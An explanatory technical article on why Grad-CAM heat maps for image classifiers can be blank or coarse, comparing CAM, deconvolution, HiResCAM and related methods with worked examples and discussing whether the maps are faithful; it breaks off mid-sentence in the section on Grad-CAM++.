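# Blank and coarse Grad-CAM heat maps, and how to tell whether a saliency map is faithful to the model

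## What Grad-CAM and deconvolution maps are

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is a method for showing which parts of a picture an image classifier relied on when it scored a particular class. It produces a heat map, laid over the picture, that is brightest where the method finds the most support for the class. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method, which is still in use. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared it with six other methods on breast MRI scans. All seven produce saliency maps, which rank the regions or pixels of an input by their importance to a model's output.

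A Grad-CAM heat map can be zero everywhere for a class to which the classifier gives a probability above 99%. Han and Kim (2019) found this with images of banknotes in *Joint Banknote Recognition and Counterfeit Detection Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Deconvolution, an older technique, tends to produce a picture full of edges and texture for a prediction like that. The two pictures can hardly both be a good account of the classifier, and it isn't obvious which one to doubt. The edges and texture may have had no bearing on the prediction, but the blank map leaves the high probability unexplained.

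### From pixels to a class score

The classifiers are convolutional neural networks. A convolutional layer slides a set of small learned filters across its input, and at each position each filter computes a weighted sum of the input values it covers. The grid of values that one filter produces for an image is called a feature map, or channel. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces every negative value with zero, and pooling layers shrink the grids, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small block.

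The network in Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) takes in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, and its convolutional layers reduce this to 256 feature maps of only 6 by 6 cells. Later layers record position less precisely but respond to more complex content. Second-layer feature maps responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, fourth-layer maps to things like dog faces, and fifth-layer maps to whole objects such as keyboards.

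The head, which is the last part of the network, turns the feature maps into one raw score per class, called a logit. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so a class's probability depends on how much larger its logit is than the others. The gradient of a logit with respect to a cell of a feature map is the rate at which the logit would change if the value in that cell rose slightly.

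Two designs of head matter here, pooled and flattened. A pooled head averages each feature map to a single number (global average pooling) and passes those numbers through one linear layer, so a feature counts the same wherever it occurs in the image. ResNet, a widely used family of classifiers, has a pooled head. A flattened head joins the cells of all the feature maps into one vector and feeds it to fully connected layers, which give every position its own weight. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, that vector has 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 entries. The banknote classifier also has a flattened head.

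### CAM, the predecessor

Grad-CAM grew out of class activation mapping, or CAM, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) described in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. CAM exploits the simplicity of the pooled head. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ for the number of cells in a feature map, and $w^c_k$ for the weight that links feature map $k$ to class $c$. Leaving out the bias, a constant that a linear layer can add, the logit is

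$$y^c = \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\;\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}.$$

Swapping the order of the sums splits the logit into one term per cell. Apart from the factor $1/Z$, each term is the inner sum on the right, $\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$, which is the CAM value for that cell. Each cell therefore shows its exact share of the class score. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero, which they said had little to no effect on classification.

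CAM only works on networks with a pooled head. To apply it to AlexNet and VGG, which have flattened heads, Zhou and colleagues replaced the fully connected layers with pooling and a single linear layer, then retrained on 1.3 million images. Accuracy mostly fell by one or two percentage points, but AlexNet's error rate rose from 42.6% to 51.1%. Adding two convolutional layers brought it down to 44.9%. The resulting CAM maps explain the modified, retrained network rather than the original.

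### Grad-CAM, step by step

Selvaraju and colleagues got rid of the retraining by taking the weights from gradients, which any such network supplies. The procedure starts by running the image through the network and storing the feature maps of one chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one. The user picks a class $c$, and backpropagation gives the gradient of its logit $y^c$ with respect to every cell of every stored feature map. Averaging the gradient over the cells of a feature map yields a single number for it, the channel weight:

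$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

Multiplying each feature map by its channel weight and adding the results gives a signed map, which can hold positive and negative cells. A final ReLU sets the negative ones to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big).$$

With a pooled head, the gradient is $w^c_k/Z$ in every cell of a feature map. Averaging it therefore loses no information, and Grad-CAM's signed map is the CAM map divided by $Z$. If the head flattens the feature maps instead, the gradient can vary from cell to cell, even in sign, and the channel weight keeps only the mean.

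The formula uses the logit instead of the probability because softmax flattens out as a probability nears 1, so its gradient shrinks towards zero. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) reports dark Grad-CAM maps in this situation and suggests removing the softmax as one remedy.

The ReLU is more of a judgement call. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to keep only the features that raise the class score, and they assumed that negative cells mostly belonged to other objects in the picture. When they left the ReLU out, the error in locating objects on the ImageNet benchmark rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. But the benchmark scores a box drawn around the object, so it favors maps that match the object. The negative cells that the ReLU removes may still have been part of the model's computation. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*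 (2025) calls the ReLU a heuristic, but argues that if it is used, it should come after the sum, as it does in Grad-CAM.

To display the map, the program enlarges the small grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells, and rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. *Grad-CAM class activation visualization* (fchollet, 2020) provides working code for the procedure in the Keras software library. One of its test images shows a dog and a cat. The network gives "chow" a logit of 4.61 and "Egyptian cat" 4.38, and the code draws a separate heat map for each. The rescaling divides each map by its own largest value, so a map with faint values can look identical to one with strong values.

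### A worked example

Suppose the last convolutional layer has just two feature maps, each of four cells:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The network's pooled head has no bias, and its weights for the class are 1 and −1. The two feature maps average 1 and 0.5, so the logit is 1 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

Raising any one cell of $A^1$ by a small amount raises the average of $A^1$ by a quarter of that amount. The gradient is therefore 0.25 in all four cells of $A^1$, and −0.25 in all four cells of $A^2$. Those are also the channel weights, since the average of four equal numbers is the number itself. The signed map and the heat map follow:

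$$0.25\,A^1-0.25\,A^2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad L^c=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The cells of the signed map add up to the logit, 0.5. The heat map keeps the top-left cell and drops the bottom-right one, even though the bottom-right value halved the class score. CAM would have given 4 and −2 instead of 1 and −0.5, but the two heat maps would look the same after rescaling and removing the negative cell.

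### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Zeiler and Fergus developed their form of deconvolution to see what individual feature maps respond to. They kept one activation in a layer, set the others to zero, and sent the signal backwards through the network, layer by layer, to the pixels. The backward pass uses flipped versions of the network's filters and keeps only positive values at each ReLU. It also uses the recorded position of the maximum in each pooling region. Because those positions come from the input image, the result looks like a piece of that image. Starting the same process from a class score gives the deconvolution map of a prediction.

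Guided backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014), also blocks the signal wherever the forward activation was zero, and gives cleaner pictures. Springenberg and colleagues point out that neither method computes a true gradient. A third kind of pixel-level map shows the plain gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced this map and compared it with deconvolution.

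Grad-CAM maps are coarser than pixel-level maps. For a 224 by 224 image, a pixel-level map has 50,176 positions, while a Grad-CAM map from the last convolutional layer of VGG has 14 × 14 = 196 cells. Grad-CAM maps also depend more on the class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found that guided backpropagation produced nearly identical pictures for the two classes, whereas Grad-CAM marked the cat for one and the dog for the other. They then showed online workers pictures made for one of the two object categories in a photograph and asked which category it was. The workers were right 53.33% of the time with deconvolution, barely better than guessing, and 61.23% of the time when the researchers multiplied the deconvolution picture by the Grad-CAM map.

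### Blank, sparse, coarse

People use "empty" and "vague" to describe heat maps with different problems and different causes. A blank map is zero everywhere, either because no cell of the signed map is positive or because a computation failed. For example, fchollet's code divides by the largest cell of the signed map, so the result is undefined if that cell is exactly zero. Adding a small constant to the divisor prevents the error, but a constant that is large relative to the map's values will darken a faint map until it looks blank. The frequency of blank maps varies between studies. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) had to discard some images because of them, while *AgroVisNet* (2026), on plant diseases, had none in 200.

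A sparse map has only a few non-zero cells, while a coarse map has few cells of any kind, each covering a large block of pixels. In VGG's last convolutional layer, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. The heat map in the worked example is both sparse and coarse. Interpolation hides coarseness by turning the blocks into smooth blobs, but it adds no detail. Selvaraju and colleagues suspected that the 14 by 14 grid was why their maps failed to pick out the thin frames of bicycles.

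### Faithful and plausible

These maps can be judged by plausibility or by faithfulness, two standards that researchers had often blurred before Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separated them in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model did to reach its output. Poolpol and colleagues define a faithful saliency map as one that identifies all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. By that definition, a blank map for a confident prediction seems to omit regions that influenced the output, while a deconvolution map that covers the whole image may include regions that had little influence.

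*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, calls a heat map for pneumonia plausible if it highlights the areas of the lung where a radiologist would expect to see signs of the disease. It scores the map's agreement with the model's internal workings separately. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of maps for mammograms, also separately measures whether a map marks the pixels the classifier uses and whether the classifier uses the lesion at all.

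Plausibility and faithfulness differ most clearly when a model has learned something it shouldn't have. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, and its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. Those are absurd reasons for calling someone a doctor, and a map that highlighted a stethoscope would have been more plausible. But the maps were probably close to faithful, because 78% of the doctors in the training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers balanced those images, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

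Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They also expect that no method will be faithful in every case, and call for grading faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no.

### Four views of the difference

There are four main ways to interpret the contrast between a blank or coarse Grad-CAM map and a full deconvolution picture. The first is that the blank or coarse map can be correct, because the chosen layer may hold no positive evidence for the class at any position, or may hold it only at low resolution. The second is that blank maps result from averaging gradients, which lets positive and negative values within a feature map cancel. This view favours variants such as HiResCAM that multiply gradient and activation cell by cell.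 The third is that coarseness comes from the layer and not from the weighting, so a finer map requires a layer with more cells. The fourth is that a map's appearance is no evidence of faithfulness, and that only experiments on the model can provide such evidence.

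## First view: a blank or coarse map can be correct

A Grad-CAM map is computed for one class at a time, so for a photograph of a dog and a cat, the map for "bus" should probably be blank. Selvaraju and colleagues held that a good visual explanation should both separate the classes and show fine detail. Deconvolution shows fine detail but doesn't separate the classes. If its map looks much the same for every class, the detail doesn't show which parts of the image support the chosen class, and a blank Grad-CAM map may be more accurate.

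### Why the cells add up to the class score

With a pooled head, this view has a proof behind it. CAM splits the logit, apart from the bias, into one term per cell, and with a pooled head those terms are the cells of Grad-CAM's signed map. Write $b^c$ for the bias of class $c$ and $S^c_{ij}$ for the value of the signed map in row $i$ and column $j$. Then

$$\sum_{i,j} S^c_{ij} = \sum_{i,j}\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij} = y^c - b^c.$$

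The cells of the signed map add up to the logit minus its bias. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) proves that HiResCAM gives the same map as CAM and Grad-CAM on a pooled head. Consistent with this, Selvaraju and colleagues report an object-location error of 60.09% for both CAM and Grad-CAM on GoogLeNet, which has a pooled head.

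Because the head is linear, setting every feature map to zero at one cell would change the logit by exactly $-S^c_{ij}$. A positive cell therefore raised the logit, compared with no activation there, and a negative cell lowered it. A blank heat map has no positive cells, so no location raised the logit, and the logit is no higher than its bias.

The earlier worked example had one feature map active in the top-left cell and another in the bottom-right cell, with weights of 1 and −1 for the class. Suppose that the first feature map responds to dogs and the second to cats, and that the class was "dog". Two more classes, also without biases, complete the picture:

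| Class | Weights | Top-left cell of signed map | Bottom-right cell of signed map | Logit | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1, −1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Top left |
| Cat | −1, 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Bottom right |
| Bus | −1, −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | Blank |

Softmax turns these logits into probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Both active cells lowered the logit for "bus", so a faithful map for that class should be blank, as this one is. But a negative logit doesn't necessarily mean a blank map. The logit for "cat" is below zero, yet its map isn't blank because one cell supports the class.

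A blank map can be correct even for a confident prediction. Giving "bus" a bias of 5 raises its logit to 3.5 and its probability to 94%, but its map stays blank because the increase comes from the constant and not from the image. A class can also win because the other logits are even lower, since softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The bias is probably not the usual cause in real classifiers, because Zhou and colleagues could remove it with little or no effect on classification.

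Even if no location raised the logit, individual features may still have done so, because each cell holds the sum of all the features' contributions at that position. If one feature adds 3 and another subtracts 4, the cell holds −1 and the heat map shows nothing there, even though the first feature supported the class.

The same arithmetic explains why a coarse map can be correct. GoogLeNet's last convolutional layer has 7 by 7 cells, so its class score splits into 49 terms and a bias, and can't be broken down more finely at that layer. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because they expected it to best balance meaningful content and spatial detail. When they tried earlier layers, the maps showed the object's location progressively less well.

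### What the final ReLU removes

Location error rose when Selvaraju and colleagues removed the final ReLU, and they took this as a sign that the negative cells belonged to other classes. They give the rise as 15.3%, but it is 15.3 percentage points, a relative increase of about a quarter.

Another result from the same experiments makes this evidence look weaker. The researchers took the absolute value of every gradient before averaging, which erases the difference between support for a class and opposition to it. The error fell to 58.19%, slightly below the 59.65% of ordinary Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that the maps looked a bit worse and that most ImageNet images contain only one class, so the benchmark hardly penalises a map for mixing classes up. That caveat is fair, but it also applies to the ReLU result, because better boxes on images with one class can't establish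 that the negative cells belonged to other classes.

Recovering the negative cells takes a single change of sign. Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the gradient before averaging it and leave the rest of the procedure alone, which gives

$$N^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k -\alpha^c_k A^k\Big) = \mathrm{ReLU}(-S^c).$$

The Grad-CAM paper calls the negated map a counterfactual explanation. The map is bright where the method finds evidence against the class. According to the paper, removing the concepts in those regions should make the network more confident of the class. In the example, the negated map for "dog" marks the cat's corner. The negated map for "bus" has values of 1 and 0.5 in the two active cells, where the ordinary map is blank.

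Drawing both the ordinary map and the negated map helps to diagnose a blank one. If only the ordinary map is blank, the signed map had negative cells and no positive ones. With a pooled head, this means the features lowered the logit wherever they had any net effect. If both maps are blank, the signed map was zero everywhere or the computation failed. An all-zero map suggests that the layer had no activation or that the channel weights were all zero. The two maps need a common scale, because the usual rescaling would make weak negative effects look as large as strong positive ones.

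### The pointing game with absent classes

If a blank map can be informative, a good method should produce dark maps for classes that are not in the image. The usual tests don't measure this. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pointing game, in which the researcher makes a map for an object category known to be in the image and scores a hit if the brightest point is on or within 15 pixels of such an object. Producing a bright map for a zebra that isn't in the image would not lower a method's score.

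Selvaraju and colleagues changed the rules so that each image got maps for the classifier's five highest-scoring classes, whether or not those objects were present. A map counted as rejecting the class if its maximum fell below a threshold, and rejecting an absent class scored as a hit. Grad-CAM got 70.58% and c-MWP 60.30%.

The rival method, c-MWP (contrastive marginal winning probability), was the best performer in the original game. It starts with a probability of 1 at the chosen class and passes it down through the network, dividing each unit's portion among the inputs that have positive weights, in proportion to weight times activation. It then subtracts a second map, made in the same way after reversing the signs of the class's weights, and keeps only the positive values. Zhang and colleagues note that some positive part always remains unless the two maps are identical, so a c-MWP map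 is almost never blank. The starting probability is also 1 for every class, so the map's brightness is only loosely connected to the class score. Selvaraju and colleagues observed that c-MWP highlighted arbitrary regions for classes that the network had predicted but the image did not contain.

Grad-CAM is more closely connected to the score. With a pooled head, the average cell of the signed map is $(y^c-b^c)/Z$, and the largest cell can't be smaller than the average. A faint map therefore implies that the logit is low relative to its bias. This helps explain why a threshold on brightness could work, but it also weakens the result, because a threshold on the logit might have rejected many of the same classes without any map.

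It is unclear whether the identity applied in this experiment, because Selvaraju and colleagues name the network as GoogLeNet in one place and as VGG-16, which has a flattened head, in another. If they used the GoogLeNet that Zhang and colleagues supplied, its training also suited the task. Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned it with a multi-label loss, which treats each category as a separate yes-or-no decision, so a logit below zero means "probably absent". A negative logit has no such meaning in an ordinary softmax classifier. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that faint Grad-CAM maps are associated with absent objects in a multi-label classifier. It is much weaker evidence about a blank map for a class that a softmax classifier has confidently chosen.

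Locating objects is also a different task from showing what a network used. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes localisation, which needs the full extent of an object, from attribution, which needs the often small cues that separate one class from another. If a network recognised a bird from its head alone, a map covering only the head would be faithful but would score badly against a bounding box around the whole bird.

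Zhang and colleagues' results show that the ranking of saliency methods can depend on the localisation test. They ran the original pointing game on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of everyday photographs, where always pointing at the centre of the image scores 69.5%. With GoogLeNet, deconvolution scored 74.3%, CAM 80.8% and c-MWP 85.1%. On a harder subset, with smaller objects and at least one other category in view, the centre scored 42.6%, deconvolution 49.4% and CAM 61.9%. This supports the complaint that deconvolution is poor at telling classes apart. But when the task was to draw a box around the main object in an ImageNet photograph, deconvolution did better than CAM, with an error of 41.6% against 48.1%. c-MWP had an error of 57.0%, because it usually highlights only the most distinctive part of an object. If localisation measured faithfulness, deconvolution would be less faithful than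 CAM on the first test and more faithful on the second.

### Crowd workers and occlusion maps

In the crowd study, Selvaraju and colleagues asked 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which of two object categories each picture was for. They tested four methods on 90 combinations of PASCAL VOC 2007 photograph and category, and collected nine answers per picture.

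With guided backpropagation alone, the workers were right 44.44% of the time, worse than guessing and worse than the 53.33% for deconvolution. With Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation picture by the enlarged Grad-CAM map, they were right 61.23% of the time. Early versions of the paper give the same 61.23% for deconvolution multiplied by Grad-CAM, but the final version corrects this to 60.37%. So the pixel-level pictures alone carried almost no class information that people could use, and the Grad-CAM map added some. The workers were still wrong nearly 40% of the time, and they never saw a Grad-CAM map by itself.

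In a second study, 54 workers compared explanations from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet on images that both networks had classified correctly. They rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to 2, with positive numbers favouring VGG-16. The average was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. Explanations that help people spot the better network are useful, but this study measured trust, and workers could also have favoured VGG-16 simply because its pictures looked tidier.

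Occlusion maps come closer to testing faithfulness because they record how the model behaves. Selvaraju and colleagues made them by covering one patch of the image at a time, rerunning the network, and storing the change in the class score at that position. They compared these maps with saliency maps using rank correlation. This is 1 if two maps rank all positions in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. Over 2,510 PASCAL images, the average correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.220 for c-MWP, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation.

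Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the earlier methods. It did score higher than they did, but its correlation of 0.254 is weak. Squaring it suggests that one ranking accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Part of the shortfall may come from the ReLU, which leaves every negative cell tied at zero, whereas an occlusion map also ranks the regions that raise the score when covered. Agreement was much better for a network that answers questions about pictures, where Selvaraju and colleagues report correlations of 0.60 for Grad-CAM and 0.42 for guided backpropagation. The correlation is undefined for a blank map because all its cells are tied.

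### Which maps and networks the identity covers

The sum identity holds for the signed map, which users rarely see. In the "dog" example, the displayed heat map adds up to 1, twice the logit. Kim and colleagues raise this objection to CAM in general, arguing that attributions should add up to the model's output and that an input should get zero only if changing it wouldn't affect the output. The displayed CAM map meets neither condition. The ReLU sets negative cells to zero, even though the model may be quite sensitive to them. A dark region in the finished map can therefore mean that the region didn't matter or that it counted against the class, and only the signed or negated map shows which.

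Kim and colleagues also question how well CAM separates similar classes. They compared maps for pairs of bird species that differ only in known body parts. For one pair, which differed in the head and wings, subtracting one CAM map from the other highlighted neither, while their own method, CALM, highlighted both. But CALM replaces the network's last layers and requires retraining, so its maps explain a different classifier. The network behind the CAM maps may have distinguished the two species in some other way.

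The most serious limit is that the identity's guarantee requires a pooled head. The crowd studies and the occlusion test on PASCAL images used VGG-16 and AlexNet, which both have flattened heads, so most of the evidence that Grad-CAM's maps are class-specific comes from networks without that guarantee. Han and Kim's banknote classifier, which produced blank maps at a probability above 99%, also has a flattened head. Draelos and Carin show that in such a network the channel weight averages weights that differ from cell to cell, and the map no longer reflects how the network calculated the class score. The map can therefore be blank even when some locations raised the logit a great deal.

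## Second view: blank maps come from averaging the gradients

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single channel weight, so it treats a feature as equally good or bad for a class wherever it occurs in the image. A flattened head can weight the same feature differently at different positions. For example, it might count a vertical stroke towards "4" on the right of a digit but against it on the left. Averaging the gradient mixes the few positions where the feature helps with the many where it would hurt, so the mean can easily be negative. If that happens for most of the active feature maps, the heat map may well be blank. The second view is that many blank maps arise this way and that the formula should change.

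### Banknotes, digits and letters

The banknote classifier that gave blank maps at probabilities above 99% is a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. It takes three aligned images of each note, in visible light, infrared reflection and infrared transmission, and outputs the denomination, the direction in which the note lies, and whether it is genuine. It made no mistakes on 3,055 test notes. Han and Kim found Grad-CAM's maps understandable in most cases. But among their examples, the maps for recognising the note were blank for 20 euros (in both series of the currency), 200 euros, 1 dollar and 2 dollars, and the maps for detecting counterfeits were blank for 50 and 100 dollars.

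They argue that negative gradients cancel positive ones in the average, which leaves almost all channel weights negative. This is plausible, but they did not publish the gradients, the signed maps or a count of how often the maps were blank. A few of the odd maps may have had another cause. The counterfeit maps for $1 and $2 notes were sparse, and the data contained no counterfeits of either, so the network could have classified those notes as genuine from the denomination alone.

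Francesco Grimaldi described a similar case in *GradCam - Zero output*, a thread on the discussion forum of the PyTorch software library. Grimaldi had trained a small classifier on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It recognised a 4 with a probability of 0.999, but the maps for "4" and "9" were blank, both with a published library and with Grimaldi's own code. After Grimaldi removed the final ReLU, the values for "4" went down to about −50 and those for "9" to about −14. The maps had been blank because the ReLU set these negative values to zero, not because the computation had failed or the gradients had vanished.

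Another forum user suggested that most of the gradients were negative, perhaps because the output had saturated: it had levelled off, and its gradient no longer reflected what had made it high. Saturation usually shrinks gradients towards zero, which is hard to reconcile with values of −50. The thread ends before anyone inspects the gradients. Grimaldi wondered whether Grad-CAM should take absolute values instead of using the ReLU, but that would also produce a bright map when the cells had truly lowered the class score. Grimaldi added that the ReLU worked fine 99% of the time.

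Ralekar, Choudhary and colleagues (2021) report a third case in *Understanding Character Recognition using Visual Explanations Derived from the Human Visual System*. Their classifier recognises letters in the Latin script and in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, and Grad-CAM gave blank maps for a few of the images. Like Han and Kim, they trace the problem to the averaging step. Their case is the easiest of the three to analyse because the network ends in one fully connected layer, while the banknote classifier has two and the digit classifier has three.

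All three classifiers have flattened heads, and the position of a mark is very informative in all three tasks. A denomination is printed in a fixed place on a note, and a stroke means different things in different parts of a letter. A head trained on such images may well learn positive weights for a feature in some places and negative weights for it in others. The gradients would then be likely to cancel when averaged, though none of the three reports includes measurements of how much the weights varied.

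### How averaging cancels the evidence

The two feature maps of the earlier worked example show the mechanism. The first had a 4 in the top-left cell, the second had a 2 in the bottom-right cell, and all the other cells were zero. Replace the pooled head with a flattened one that has a single fully connected layer and no bias. Its weights for the class are

$$G^1=\begin{pmatrix}3&-2\\-2&-2\end{pmatrix},\qquad G^2=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

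Because there is only one linear layer, these weights are also the gradients of the logit. The logit is 4 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 14. The top-left cell contributes 12 and the bottom-right cell contributes 2, so both active cells support the class. No other cell has any effect.

Grad-CAM averages each grid of gradients. The channel weights are (3 − 2 − 2 − 2)/4 = −0.75 and (−1 − 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = −0.5, which gives

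$$-0.75\,A^1-0.5\,A^2=\begin{pmatrix}-3&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad L^c=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The heat map is blank even though the image strongly supports the class. The negative gradients that distort the averages all belong to cells where the feature was absent. The network multiplied each one by zero when it computed the logit, so none of them affected the prediction. Grad-CAM still includes them in the averages, so they determine the sign it gives the whole feature map.

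Here the negated map would be bright at the top left, which would suggest that this cell is evidence against the class, but setting the cell to zero would lower the logit from 14 to 2. The sum identity also fails, since the cells of the signed map add up to −4 instead of 14. Comparing the ordinary and negated maps is therefore a reliable way to diagnose a blank map only if the head is pooled.

Ralekar and colleagues give a statistical reason to expect such blanks. They treat the final layer's weights as independent draws from a normal distribution. In their trained network, the mean weight was slightly negative, at −0.0017. Without gradient averaging, each cell of the map is a sum over the feature maps of one weight times the activation at that cell. With averaging, each weight is replaced by the mean of all $n^2$ weights in an $n$ by $n$ grid. The cell's expected value stays the same, but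 its standard deviation shrinks by a factor of $n$, so a cell with a slightly negative expected value is more likely to be negative. For instance, a cell with a 46% chance of being positive without averaging would have a 24% chance with averaging on a 7 by 7 grid.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. Training should produce positive weights where a class's features usually appear, so the weights and activations ought to be related when the prediction is correct. That probably strengthens the case against averaging, because averaging discards the relation between weight and position. But the argument depends on the mean weight being negative. If it were positive, averaging would make blank maps less likely.

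### HiResCAM

The most direct repair is to leave out the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies the gradient and the activation in each cell, and only then adds up the feature maps:

$$H^c_{ij}=\sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}.$$

As in Grad-CAM, a final ReLU sets negative cells to zero. In the example, $H^c$ is 3 × 4 = 12 at the top left and 1 × 2 = 2 at the bottom right, so it recovers each cell's exact contribution to the logit. Draelos and Carin point out that Grad-CAM can't do this, because a single channel weight can only scale or invert a whole feature map. They suspect that the averaging was carried over from the pooling in CAM's architecture.

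Their proof that HiResCAM is faithful covers any network that ends in one fully connected layer, with the method applied to the last convolutional layer. Write $w^{ck}_{ij}$ for the weight that links cell $(i,j)$ of feature map $k$ to class $c$. The logit is

$$y^c=b^c+\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^{ck}_{ij}A^k_{ij}.$$

Changing $A^k_{ij}$ changes the logit by $w^{ck}_{ij}$ times as much, so the gradient is $w^{ck}_{ij}$. Substituting this into the HiResCAM formula gives $H^c_{ij}=\sum_k w^{ck}_{ij}A^k_{ij}$, which is the inner sum in the formula for the logit. Each cell of the map is therefore the part of the class score that came from that location, and the cells add up to the logit minus its bias.

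So HiResCAM can't give a blank map in such a network if the logit is greater than its bias, since numbers with a positive sum can't all be zero or negative. A blank map is still possible for a class that the image doesn't support. Ralekar and colleagues, who arrived at the same formula and called it modified Grad-CAM, say it avoids the possibility of blank maps, but that is true only for classes with a logit above the bias.

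The second view is easy to test on a network with one fully connected layer. If the Grad-CAM map is blank and the HiResCAM map of the same layer isn't, averaging the gradients caused the blank map. If both are blank, no location made a net positive contribution to the logit, and the first view applies.

The proof does not extend to heads with several fully connected layers, because the ReLUs between them mean that a feature's gradient may not reflect its contribution to the logit. Suppose such a head has one hidden unit that computes $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(5-a)$ from a feature value $a$, and the logit is $5-h$. When $a$ is 6, the hidden unit is off and the logit is 5. A small change in $a$ does not change the logit, so the gradient is zero, and both Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give zero. Yet setting $a$ to 0 would lower the logit from 5 to 0, so the feature was responsible for the whole score.

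Draelos and Carin say they know of no gradient-based method that is guaranteed, for every kind of convolutional network, to mark only the locations the model used. For sensitive applications, they recommend CAM with a pooled head, or HiResCAM with a head that has a single fully connected layer. The banknote and digit classifiers have neither kind of head. HiResCAM might well have given non-blank maps for them, but without that guarantee.

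### Pixel-wise Grad-CAM

Han and Kim's own remedy, pixel-wise Grad-CAM or pGrad-CAM, also works cell by cell. It first smooths the gradient of each feature map by replacing each value with a weighted average of the values around it. Then it sets the negative results to zero, multiplies by the activations, and adds up the feature maps:

$$P^c=\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(g_\sigma * \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k}\Big)\odot A^k.$$

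$g_\sigma *$ denotes the smoothing, $\sigma$ sets how far it reaches, and $\odot$ denotes cell-by-cell multiplication. Without the smoothing, pGrad-CAM gives 12 and 2 in the worked example, as HiResCAM does.

Han and Kim's map can be blank even when some gradients are positive, although they write that it can't. The smoothing comes before the ReLU, so negative neighbours can cancel a positive gradient. In the example, suppose each smoothed value takes 60% of its weight from the cell itself and 40% from the other three. The gradient at the top left becomes 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1, and the one at the bottom right 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2. The map then has values of 4 and 0.4. If the cell's own share is only 30%, the smoothed gradients are −0.5 and −0.4, and the map is blank. With equal shares of 25%, the smoothing reproduces Grad-CAM's averages of −0.75 and −0.5. The map would also be blank if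 the only positive gradients were in cells with no activation.

In practice, pGrad-CAM filled in the blank banknote maps. It marked the upper digits on the 20-euro notes, and the central portrait and areas near the sides on the 1- and 2-dollar notes. Han and Kim consider these reasonable places to look, but they judged only plausibility and did not check whether covering the digits would change the prediction. Because the method's design makes a blank map unlikely, a non-blank map is weak evidence that the blank Grad-CAM map was wrong.

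### Grad-CAM++

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2018) designed the best-known variant, *Grad-CAM++*, for a different purpose. They wanted maps that cover whole objects, and every object if a picture contains several. In their example, an object activates 15, 4 and 2 cells in three feature maps of 80 cells each. If the gradient is 1 in the active cells and 0 elsewhere, averaging gives channel weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the parts of the object that activate few cells fade from the map.

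Their solution replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of positive gradients. Writing $g^k_{ij}$ for the gradient of the logit in a cell, the channel weight is

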